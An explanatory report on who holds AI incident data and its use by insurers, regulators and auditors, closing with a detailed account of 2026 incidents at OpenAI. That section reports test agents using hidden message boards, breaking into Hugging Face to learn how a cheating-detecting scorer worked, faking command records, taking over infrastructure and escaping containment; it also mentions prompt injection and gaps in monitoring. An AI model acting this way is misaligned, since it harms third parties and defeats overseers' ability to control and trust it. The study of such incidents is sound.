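# Who holds AI incident data, and what that means for insurers, regulators and auditors

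## What is AI incident data, and who holds it?

AI incident data are records of incidents in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits, including their causes, severity and cost. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have long collected similar records through formal reporting systems. The companies that build and run AI systems hold the fullest records of AI incidents. Insurers, regulators and auditors, the main outsiders who have to judge these systems, mostly see what the companies choose or are legally required to tell them.

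A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains an AI model and usually also runs it for customers. A deployer, which might be a bank or a hospital group, uses a developer's model in its own product or operations. The record of a single failure is usually split between the developer and the deployer, and everyone else holds only small parts of it.

### A misdirected payment

Suppose a bookkeeping firm lets an AI agent pay its clients' bills. An agent is an AI system that takes an instruction in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts through software tools, in this case an inbox, a ledger and a connection to a bank. The firm rents the underlying model from a developer. In one week the agent sends forty payments, totalling £90,000, to the wrong accounts, and nobody notices until an unpaid supplier stops delivering to one of the clients.

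It is hard to tell from the money alone why it happened, because the bank statement looks the same whatever the cause. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with security incidents involving agents, lists a malfunctioning tool, the wrong tool, the wrong arguments and the wrong sequence of tools as possible origins. Any of these could apply here. For example, the agent may have entered an old account number or paid before it checked the ledger. A fraudster may also have hidden an instruction in an emailed invoice, which is known as prompt injection. To tell the causes apart, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask for activity logs (all the agent's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model wrote down), documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools. No outsider in the example has any of this at first.

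| Party | What it probably holds | What it probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model inputs and outputs, written reasoning, version and change history, internal test results, traffic from other deployers | The loss in money, and often any sign that the payments were wrong |
| Deployer (the bookkeeper) | Its instructions to the agent, tool calls, permissions, complaints, the cost of repair | The model's training and change history; whether other firms had the same failure |
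| Customer (the client) | A bank statement and an angry supplier | Any record of how the agent chose the account |
| Insurer | The bookkeeper's application form and, if the firm claims, a claim file | Near misses, volume of use, failures at firms it does not insure |
| Regulator | Mandatory reports, perhaps a complaint | Most of what falls below the reporting threshold |
| Press | Whatever a client or an employee tells a reporter | The logs, and the number of payments that went right |

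The data the developer holds depends on the contract. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. They also report that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If the bookkeeper has such an agreement, or the client complains in week six, the bookkeeper may have the best surviving record of the agent's week.

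The insurer may not even learn that AI was involved. An ordinary professional liability policy may neither include nor exclude losses involving AI, which insurers call silent coverage, so the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced. The regulator may not get a report either. California and New York require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but forty stray payments would probably count as neither.

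The press and the public databases that draw on it come last. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into such a database as a funnel. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure, and a record must survive and reach a person who reports it. The report must then reach the database and fall within its scope. The bookkeeper's error could drop out at the recognition step if the client mistakes it for a clerk's slip. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral is far more likely to get through.

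### Four kinds of record

People use "incident data" loosely for several things that serve different purposes. One is the incident report, which describes a particular event, but definitions of an incident vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that the OECD and the EU AI Act count only harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, also includes "near harm". The paper lists as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure make one incident or many, so a database could record the bookkeeper's bad week as one event or as forty.

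A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a bank rejects an account number or a clerk cancels a transfer in time. It produces no claim or complaint and seldom a news story, so usually only the party whose safeguard worked has a record of it. Near misses are therefore the easiest part of the record to lose, although they show how often a system depends on its last safeguard. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect data on them, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on agents that escape their limits, reaches a similar conclusion about disclosure and calls for counting contained cases as well as failures.

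Usage logs show how much work a system did, whether in payments, messages or hours. Insurers call this exposure data. The same log that would explain the misdirected payments also provides this figure, which is much less sensitive than the details an investigator needs. An investigator has to read the invoices, whereas a count of the agent's payments doesn't reveal anyone's business dealings.

Internal test results are the developer's own measurements, from standard evaluations and from red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to find its weaknesses. Unlike incident reports, they can cover failures that have not yet happened to anyone. But they are a poor substitute for a record of real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves afterwards. In one study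 it cites, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

### From counts to rates

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent made 200,000 payments in the year of the forty errors, while a rival's agent made 5,000 and misdirected ten. The bookkeeper's agent made more errors, but its error rate was one in 5,000, against one in 500 for the rival's, so it was ten times as reliable. A rate needs both a numerator (the incidents) and a denominator (the amount of use), and either figure alone can mislead.

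An insurer's arithmetic starts from the same place:

expected loss = incidents per payment × average cost per incident × number of payments

For the bookkeeper that is 1/5,000 × £2,250 × 200,000, or £90,000 a year. If the firm doubles its use of the agent and nothing else changes, the figure doubles, and an insurer that tracks only the firm's headcount will miss the increase.

Outsiders who lack data on how much AI is used have to estimate it to calculate an incident rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes incident counts from the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and divides them by "exposure proxies", stand-ins for the amount of AI use in a given domain. It also corrects for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to separate a rise in harm from a rise in attention.

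Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to build a broader measure, an AI counterpart to road deaths per mile driven. They divided an incident index by a usage index. The incident index averaged public incident reports, lawsuits, and the moderation and account-ban figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. The usage index averaged user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending on models. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to about 19 times, so the ratio fell to roughly a fifth of its starting level. It still fell whichever single series they left out.

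That is decent evidence that use has grown faster than recorded incidents, but weak evidence of how often systems fail, as Trout and colleagues largely concede. A company that spends more on detection bans more accounts, which raises the numerator without any extra harm. Businesses also have reputational reasons to keep quiet about their failures, which lowers it. The result also depends on which series is used. Public incidents divided by business spending fell to 8.7 per cent of the 2023 level in two years, whereas OpenAI's moderation actions divided by ChatGPT messages, the only comparison drawn from a single company, fell only to 87.5 per cent of its starting level in one year. The periods differ and a moderation action is not a harm, but the range is still too wide to price the bookkeeper's policy.

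### What developers know and others do not

Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows facts that another needs and lacks. The bookkeeper knows that its clerk stopped checking transfers in March, but its insurer does not. Such asymmetries cause two well-known problems in insurance. Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier customers to buy cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. If every firm is charged the same price, a firm with an error-prone agent is more likely to buy cover than a careful firm. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss, as when the bookkeeper stops using a clerk at all once it is insured. A deployer can be on both sides of the asymmetry, since it knows more than its insurer but less than the AI's developer.

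Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal evaluations. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. Some of it is proprietary data, which a firm keeps from its rivals and the public. Firms have legitimate reasons for this, including protecting intellectual property and the security of the model, but secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed material. Leading developers also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so an incident may involve a model that no outsider has used.

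The most detailed inventory of the gap comes from litigation. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied court disputes over AI and older automated systems and found seven sources of asymmetry between the companies and those who challenge them:

1. The model itself, which an outsider would need in order to test how it responds to different inputs.
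2. Data, meaning the material used in training, human feedback and benchmarking.
3. Documentation of design decisions, which is hard to infer from outside and for that reason closely guarded.
4. Logs and other traces from after release, the main source on how a system behaves in practice.
5. Expertise, without which a challenger may not know what to ask for.
6. Compute, the processing power that large-scale testing consumes.
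7. Infrastructure, the in-house tooling that makes analysis practical.

People arguing about access tend to concentrate on the first four. The other three determine whether access is useful. For example, a small insurer that received the bookkeeper's complete logs might have nobody who could interpret them.

Cen and colleagues use "privatization of proof" to describe situations in which outsiders must justify a request for evidence but need that evidence to do so. They traced 24 proceedings in which defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program, and in 21 the courts declined to order disclosure. Written descriptions are not always an adequate substitute for the code. When a court allowed access to the code of a comparable program, an audit found a design choice, absent from the documentation, that overstated the likelihood of guilt.

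Cen and colleagues add that one kind of access can often replace another, so good documentation and enough compute may partly make up for limited access to the model. Their cases come from adversarial lawsuits, however, and insurers and regulators probably have an easier time getting information. An insurer can refuse to sell a policy until it gets answers, and a regulator may have legal powers to demand them.

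### How exclusive the record is

The developer does not have a complete record of an incident. Its systems record that the model produced an account number, but the evidence that the number was wrong is in the client's ledger, and the developer learns of the error only if someone complains. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the signals of an incident are scattered across cloud providers, developers and the applications built on top, and that no single actor can see them all. Bengio and colleagues describe information sharing between developers, deployers and infrastructure providers as fragmented.

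Developers and deployers also miss incidents in data they do hold. Agents often fail silently, as Trout and colleagues put it, meaning that the software keeps running but produces plausible, wrong results. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The volume of data also makes incidents harder to find. OpenAI has said that a review of its own agents' activity logs will take months, according to *Deviant Machines*.

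Even a company with full access may be unable to determine what caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter its users. The company had the training records, the change history and the model, but Ezell and colleagues point out that it could still only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have together caused the problem.

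So exclusive access to incident data is a matter of degree. A developer that runs its own model can best see the model's internals and its total use across deployers, while the deployer and its customers can best see harm and cost. Calculating a rate of loss requires data from both sides, and neither is obliged by default to help the other combine it.

### Pricing, enforcing, verifying

Insurers, regulators and auditors all want more of this record, but not the same parts of it.

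To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often incidents happen across many firms, how much they cost, and how much the AI systems were used. It doesn't need names for this, but the figures must be recent. Trout and colleagues estimate that data on agents lose their value in months rather than years.

To enforce a rule, a regulator needs details of a specific event, including which company was responsible, the sequence of causes, and when somebody knew about it. It cannot fine a company on the basis of an average over a hundred anonymous firms.

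Auditors check a company's systems or conduct against a standard or the company's own statements. Because a developer's summary is what they are checking, they need the underlying records and a way to tell whether the developer has handed over all of them.

A disclosure can therefore help one of these parties and do little for the others. An anonymous pool of loss data would help insurers, but a regulator couldn't use it to identify which companies to pursue. Confidential reports help the regulator but not insurers, who can't see them when pricing policies. Trout and colleagues expect much of what companies file under the EU AI Act to stay with the authorities.

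## How much can outsiders learn without the developer's records?

Outsiders can learn about AI incidents from press reports, court dockets and public incident databases. These sources give a fair picture of what kinds of failures occur, but they are a poor guide to how often, because they include a failure only if somebody notices it and has a reason to publicise it.

### How an event enters the public record

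The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Most contributors come across a news story and forward it, though some run keyword searches. Editors then decide whether the story describes a distinct incident, but they don't investigate it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records public allegations of harm or near harm and does not rule on every factual claim.

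The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automates most of this work. A news service supplies clusters of articles about AI, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, but some of these were duplicates. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may count a story that resurfaces a month later as a second incident. It also picks up general articles about trends. The framework's researchers searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and got 77 matches. Three individual cases remained after they removed the duplicates and trend pieces. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that news reports probably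 capture only a subset of incidents, and describes plans to add open submissions and court rulings.

Court records cover only the incidents that someone sues over, and a claimant needs a lawyer, a legal theory and a defendant worth suing. If the parties settle before anyone files, the courts have no record of the dispute. The bookkeeper's clients, for example, would probably accept a refund and an apology rather than sue. A court complaint can be far more detailed than a news story, but it is still one side's allegation, and the case may settle before a court tests it.

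Outsiders who read companies' filings will learn little about AI incidents that the press has not already found, because companies rarely report them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third database, AIAAIC, into 9,001 incidents. They compared 1,901 of these with the disclosures that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The company had reported the specific incident in only 33 cases (1.7 per cent). For half of the incidents, it had not mentioned even that general type of risk, either beforehand or in its next filing. The law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, so these omissions aren't necessarily concealment. The filings also omit private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company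 except Alphabet.

### What stays out

Silent failures go unreported. The framework's example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist takes an interest, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, raises a similar problem with harms that build up slowly. Emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that a newspaper could cover, so the databases probably under-count it.

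Failures in a developer's own tests usually become public only if the developer publishes them or the test damages someone else's systems. Such damage occurred in summer 2026, when models in an OpenAI security evaluation compromised another AI company. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed. The paper also notes that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trouble observing incidents at all. In those cases, there may be no central record for outsiders to request.

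Press attention also changes for reasons unrelated to risk. Research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on aviation accident data, found that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as accidents became less frequent. In aviation, outsiders can check press coverage against official investigations, although only 57 per cent of the 269 commercial accidents in one industry list for 2018–2023 had a published final report. Most AI incidents have no official investigation.

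### RAND's count of incidents and lawsuits

In September 2026 the US research organisation RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson. They read insurers' policy filings and took their incident data from existing public collections. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that they examined 713 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and 249 lawsuits in the Database of AI Litigation, all involving generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

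Misinformation and deepfakes account for 599 of the incidents, or 84 per cent. Most of the lawsuits (150, or 60 per cent) instead allege that developers infringed intellectual property or trained their models improperly. Hinton takes the incident figures to show where documented harm is happening. That may be right, but deepfakes are unusually easy to document because their makers generally want people to see them. Copyright holders often have lawyers and a wealthy defendant. Neither advantage applies to a small firm whose agent paid the wrong supplier. Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that deployers "barely register" in the data. According to Hinton, RAND also cautions that confirmation of the incidents in these databases is incomplete.

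Findings depend on which incidents a study includes. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, 796 (42 per cent) were system failures, meaning that a system malfunctioned, gave false information or had a security weakness. But their sample includes older kinds of AI, such as driver assistance, and five companies, including Tesla, account for 76 per cent of it.

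Even the number of lawsuits is uncertain. Trout and colleagues started from the same litigation database as RAND, removed duplicates, filtered by keyword and ended up with 173 suits filed between 2023 and 2025. *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk*, a white paper from Armilla, which sells AI insurance, counts 189 matters since 2012. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re cites data showing more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025. These collections cover different periods and define an AI case differently, so none of the totals is simply wrong. But an insurer that used them to estimate how often its customers might face a claim could be off by a factor of four, even without counting unreported disputes.

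### The incident-to-usage ratio, step by step

Trout and colleagues tried to find a trend in data like these by calculating a ratio of incidents to usage. The ratio combines four series on incidents with five on usage, and it fell to about a fifth of its starting level between 2023 and 2025. The research group Epoch AI supplied most of the usage figures, and the investment firm Menlo Ventures supplied the estimate of business spending.

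| Index | Series | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AIID reports on generative and frontier AI | Press attention raises the count; boredom with routine failures lowers it |
| Incidents | OpenAI's figures: notices and moderation actions under an EU law, and child-safety reports | More spending on detection raises them; the EU figures start in 2024 |
| Incidents | Anthropic's figures: banned accounts and child-safety reports | No 2023 figure for bans, and part of 2024 is an estimate |
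| Incidents | Lawsuits | Mostly American; a suit is an allegation |
| Usage | Monthly Gemini users | Shows how many people use it, not how much |
| Usage | Weekly ChatGPT users | Same problem |
| Usage | Daily ChatGPT messages | Starts in 2024 |
| Usage | Tokens (units of text or other data) that models process | Long written reasoning and AI in Google Search inflate it |
| Usage | Business spending on access to models | Omits models that firms run in-house |

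Trout and colleagues scale each series to equal 1 in 2023 before averaging. They count business spending twice because the other four usage series mainly reflect consumers.

Trout and colleagues also had to clean the data. In 2024 OpenAI removed a large batch of shared ChatGPT links when it withdrew a feature, and these removals would have made up over 80 per cent of its own-initiative moderation actions that year. The researchers left them out, which seems right, since the removals reflected a product decision and not an increase in harm. Outsiders can make that correction only if somebody explains what the figures contain.

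Trout and colleagues checked the result by recalculating it without each series in turn. The 2025 ratio ranged from 11.2 per cent of its starting level, when ChatGPT users were left out, to 30.9 per cent, when the AIID was left out. They also left out every possible pair of series, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. The exception left out the AIID and the lawsuits, so the only incident data remaining were OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures. The incident index then rose to 145.8 times its starting level, and the ratio climbed steeply. The researchers attribute this partly to missing data for 2023. That is plausible, but it means that the developers' published figures cannot confirm the decline on their own.

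Gaps in the data may also affect the main result. The full incident index was 3.77 in 2025, but it rises to 5.94 without the AIID. It therefore cannot be a plain average of four series that all start at 1 in 2023, because removing one of four positive numbers that average 3.77 cannot raise the average above 5.03. The most likely explanation is the treatment of the series that have no usable figure for 2023.

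Leaving out one or two series can't reveal a bias that several sources share, such as growing under-reporting of AI failures, which would make the technology look safer than it is. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting heavily outweighs the effect of press attention in the AIID. They acknowledge that three annual figures cannot establish a statistical trend, and that the incident index mixes actual harms, prevented harms and legal allegations.

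### What public data are good for

For some purposes, an outsider doesn't need a rate. A single well-documented case proves that a type of failure is possible. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) points out that public reports can show an insurer what types of things go wrong. Court records can show which features of an AI deployment judges and regulators examine and how they divide damages, which is why Armilla built its own litigation database.

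The public record probably also covers severe losses better than small ones, since large losses are harder to keep quiet. Trout and colleagues use it to trace how the stakes have risen. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. An insurer can consider such cases when setting a policy's maximum payout, without help from a developer.

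Trends are harder, but public data can sometimes reveal them. If a database records the same share of incidents every year, even one in a thousand, its count will double when the number of incidents doubles. The framework relies on this reasoning, and its study of chatbots and self-harm is probably the best demonstration of what outsiders can do. The researchers wanted to know how many US conversations per year included a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraging them or failing to discourage them. The AIID contained two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, far too few to measure something that happens in private conversations.

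They therefore built an estimate from other published figures. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to all US chatbot users, whom they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. That gives roughly 51,000 people a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025. They also derived a failure rate from OpenAI's figures on its models' responses. It was about 60 per cent until July 2025 and fell to 8 per cent in the last three months of that year.

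| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds. A regulator would want to know both, and a raw incident count could not have shown the improvement. But the estimates are rough. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately challenging conversations, so the failure rates may be too high for ordinary ones. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they found only a 58.6 per cent probability that use was growing and the harm rate falling.

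This success also depended on a developer, because the two most important inputs were OpenAI's own figures. Google had published no comparable share for Gemini by May 2026. Without such figures, the method often fails. The researchers could not classify the trend in either AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

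### What an absence of incidents proves

An insurer might take comfort from a group of customers with no incidents. How much comfort is justified depends on the size of the group. Suppose the insurer observes n client-years, where a client-year is one client using an agent for one year, and treats each as an independent trial. If the probability of an incident in any client-year is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

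(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. By this approximation, 300 client-years without an incident rule out only rates above 1 per cent, while 30,000 rule out rates above 0.01 per cent. If an incident costs £1 million, the expected loss per client per year could be as high as £10,000 in the first case, but no more than £100 in the second. An insurer with only 300 incident-free client-years cannot tell which of these two figures is closer to the true expected loss.

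The upper bound rises when some incidents stay unknown. If only one in ten becomes known, the bound is 30/n, and the same 300 client-years rule out only rates above 10 per cent. The bound also assumes that incidents are independent across clients, which they are not when clients rent the same model. Trout and colleagues cite a figure that three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments, so one faulty update could affect most of an insurer's customers at once. An insurer can therefore infer little about next year's risk from a year without such an update.

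Insurers also have little time to collect data, because developers keep changing the product. To collect 30,000 client-years in three months, an insurer would need 120,000 clients using the agent. A large developer may have that many business customers, but an insurer that has just begun to sell AI cover almost certainly does not. The public databases can't supply the missing data, because they don't record how many clients used a system or how many of them had no trouble.

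## What did the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic reveal about who knew what?

Few AI failures have left as detailed a record of who found out what, and when, as the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI held the fullest record of what its agents had done, yet Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and told the public about it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. More details came out over the next four months from OpenAI, investigators it had invited in and California's attorney general. In October, Anthropic disclosed a series of smaller incidents, one of which it had taken about two months to notice.

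### Two halves of one record

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, the security team opened an incident after heavy agent activity disabled an internal service. The leaders who handled the incident did not know about the message board that the internal team had already seen. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and the cybersecurity tests resumed.

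The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had ended the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and reconstructed a timeline from more than 17,000 logged events. The company knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose it was. It thought the agents might be running on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or on an open-weight model with no restrictions.

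OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies then discovered they were investigating the same event. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials, two of which it had already replaced because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

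Later accounts simplify this. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes to OpenAI the claim that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The technical report does not fully support either version. OpenAI's own tool raised the alarm, but it did so six days after the attack had ended and about a different target. Establishing the link required evidence from both companies.

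OpenAI could have known about the incident sooner. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident. Even so, the warning signs were in records the company was already keeping. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the delay at a week, during which OpenAI held detailed data on an incident it did not know had happened.

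### How the public account grew

The public learned the rest in instalments:

| Date (2026) | What became public | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An autonomous AI system had broken into Hugging Face | The victim |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's | The developer |
| 28 July | The agents had also accessed four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests | The developer |
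| 29 July | A detailed technical account of the intrusion | The victim, with the developer's help |
| 5 August | Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May | The developer, at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in late May | The developer |
| 26 August | About 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack | Investigators whom the developer had invited |
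| 16 November | OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control (an allegation) | A state attorney general |

Hugging Face, the victim, published a 23-page report four weeks before OpenAI published its 37-page one (Fortune, 2026). Forlini found OpenAI's report less technical. Hugging Face included lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI included no code and omitted the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents. But a victim can describe only what happened on its own systems. Hugging Face could not have learned from its logs about the warning signs in May or how often OpenAI's agents had escaped before.

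Regulators weren't much better informed than the public. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month.

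Other US states had to ask about the breach, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were seeking answers. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents from AI firms, breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting rules.

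### METR's six days at OpenAI

In late July OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and unedited reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI had blocked its own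 researchers from using that model too.

This was far more than any outsider could have learned from press reports, and it changed the account of both the attack's scale and its purpose. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that before the investigation, people had believed only one or two agents were involved. OpenAI's July statement had also described the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions to a test. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the required answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because they judged that it might recognise their answers as cheating.

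The investigation also shows how an outsider can check whether a developer has handed over everything. On the first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader, partly overlapping set of 1,196. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of it. Without the board as a second record of the same events, they would have had to trust OpenAI that no transcripts were missing.

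The records may not be entirely reliable, because the agents could have altered them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after the agents had gained administrator access to the systems that hosted it. METR saw no sign that any agent had succeeded in deleting messages, but could not rule it out. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of some of their commands, although every case METR found was a small and obvious experiment.

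The three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not read them all, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR found no evidence that the model had lied, but METR was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

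The agreement limited METR to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern. METR could therefore say a good deal about what the agents did in one week, but almost nothing about how often such incidents happen.

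OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the engagement. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. The investigators also worried that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, and I see no reason to doubt them, but readers cannot tell what the report would have contained without that worry.

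### More than 80 against 27

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, didn't need an invitation from OpenAI to investigate it. His office announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the company on 30 September. On 16 November it sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents over 80 times in tests, although it had told the public about only 27 cases.

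No court has tested the complaint's claims, which are made on "information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes them but has not yet proved them. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards, described its efforts since July as "extensive and transparent", and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. In the quoted remarks, he neither disputed nor explained the two figures.

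If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public had heard of at most about a third of the incidents. But they may count different things, because Xinhua refers to lost control, while *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) refers to agents that escaped containment. An agent could break out of its test environment without touching anyone else's systems, and OpenAI might reasonably have told investigators about such a case without announcing it. OpenAI may also have found some of the incidents after its last public disclosure. The gap doesn't establish that the company hid 53 comparable incidents, but it is a good reason to ask OpenAI for a list with dates and consequences.

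Even so, the attorney general obtained a total number of incidents, which the other sources had not supplied. Hugging Face knew about one incident, and METR had agreed not to ask about a wider pattern. The news reports do not establish whether OpenAI gave the figure in answer to the subpoena or in some other exchange with investigators, but the attorney general could compel an answer either way.

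### Incidents that the victims did not recognise

Hugging Face at least knew that someone had attacked it, but some of the organisations in Anthropic's disclosure had little chance of noticing anything unusual.

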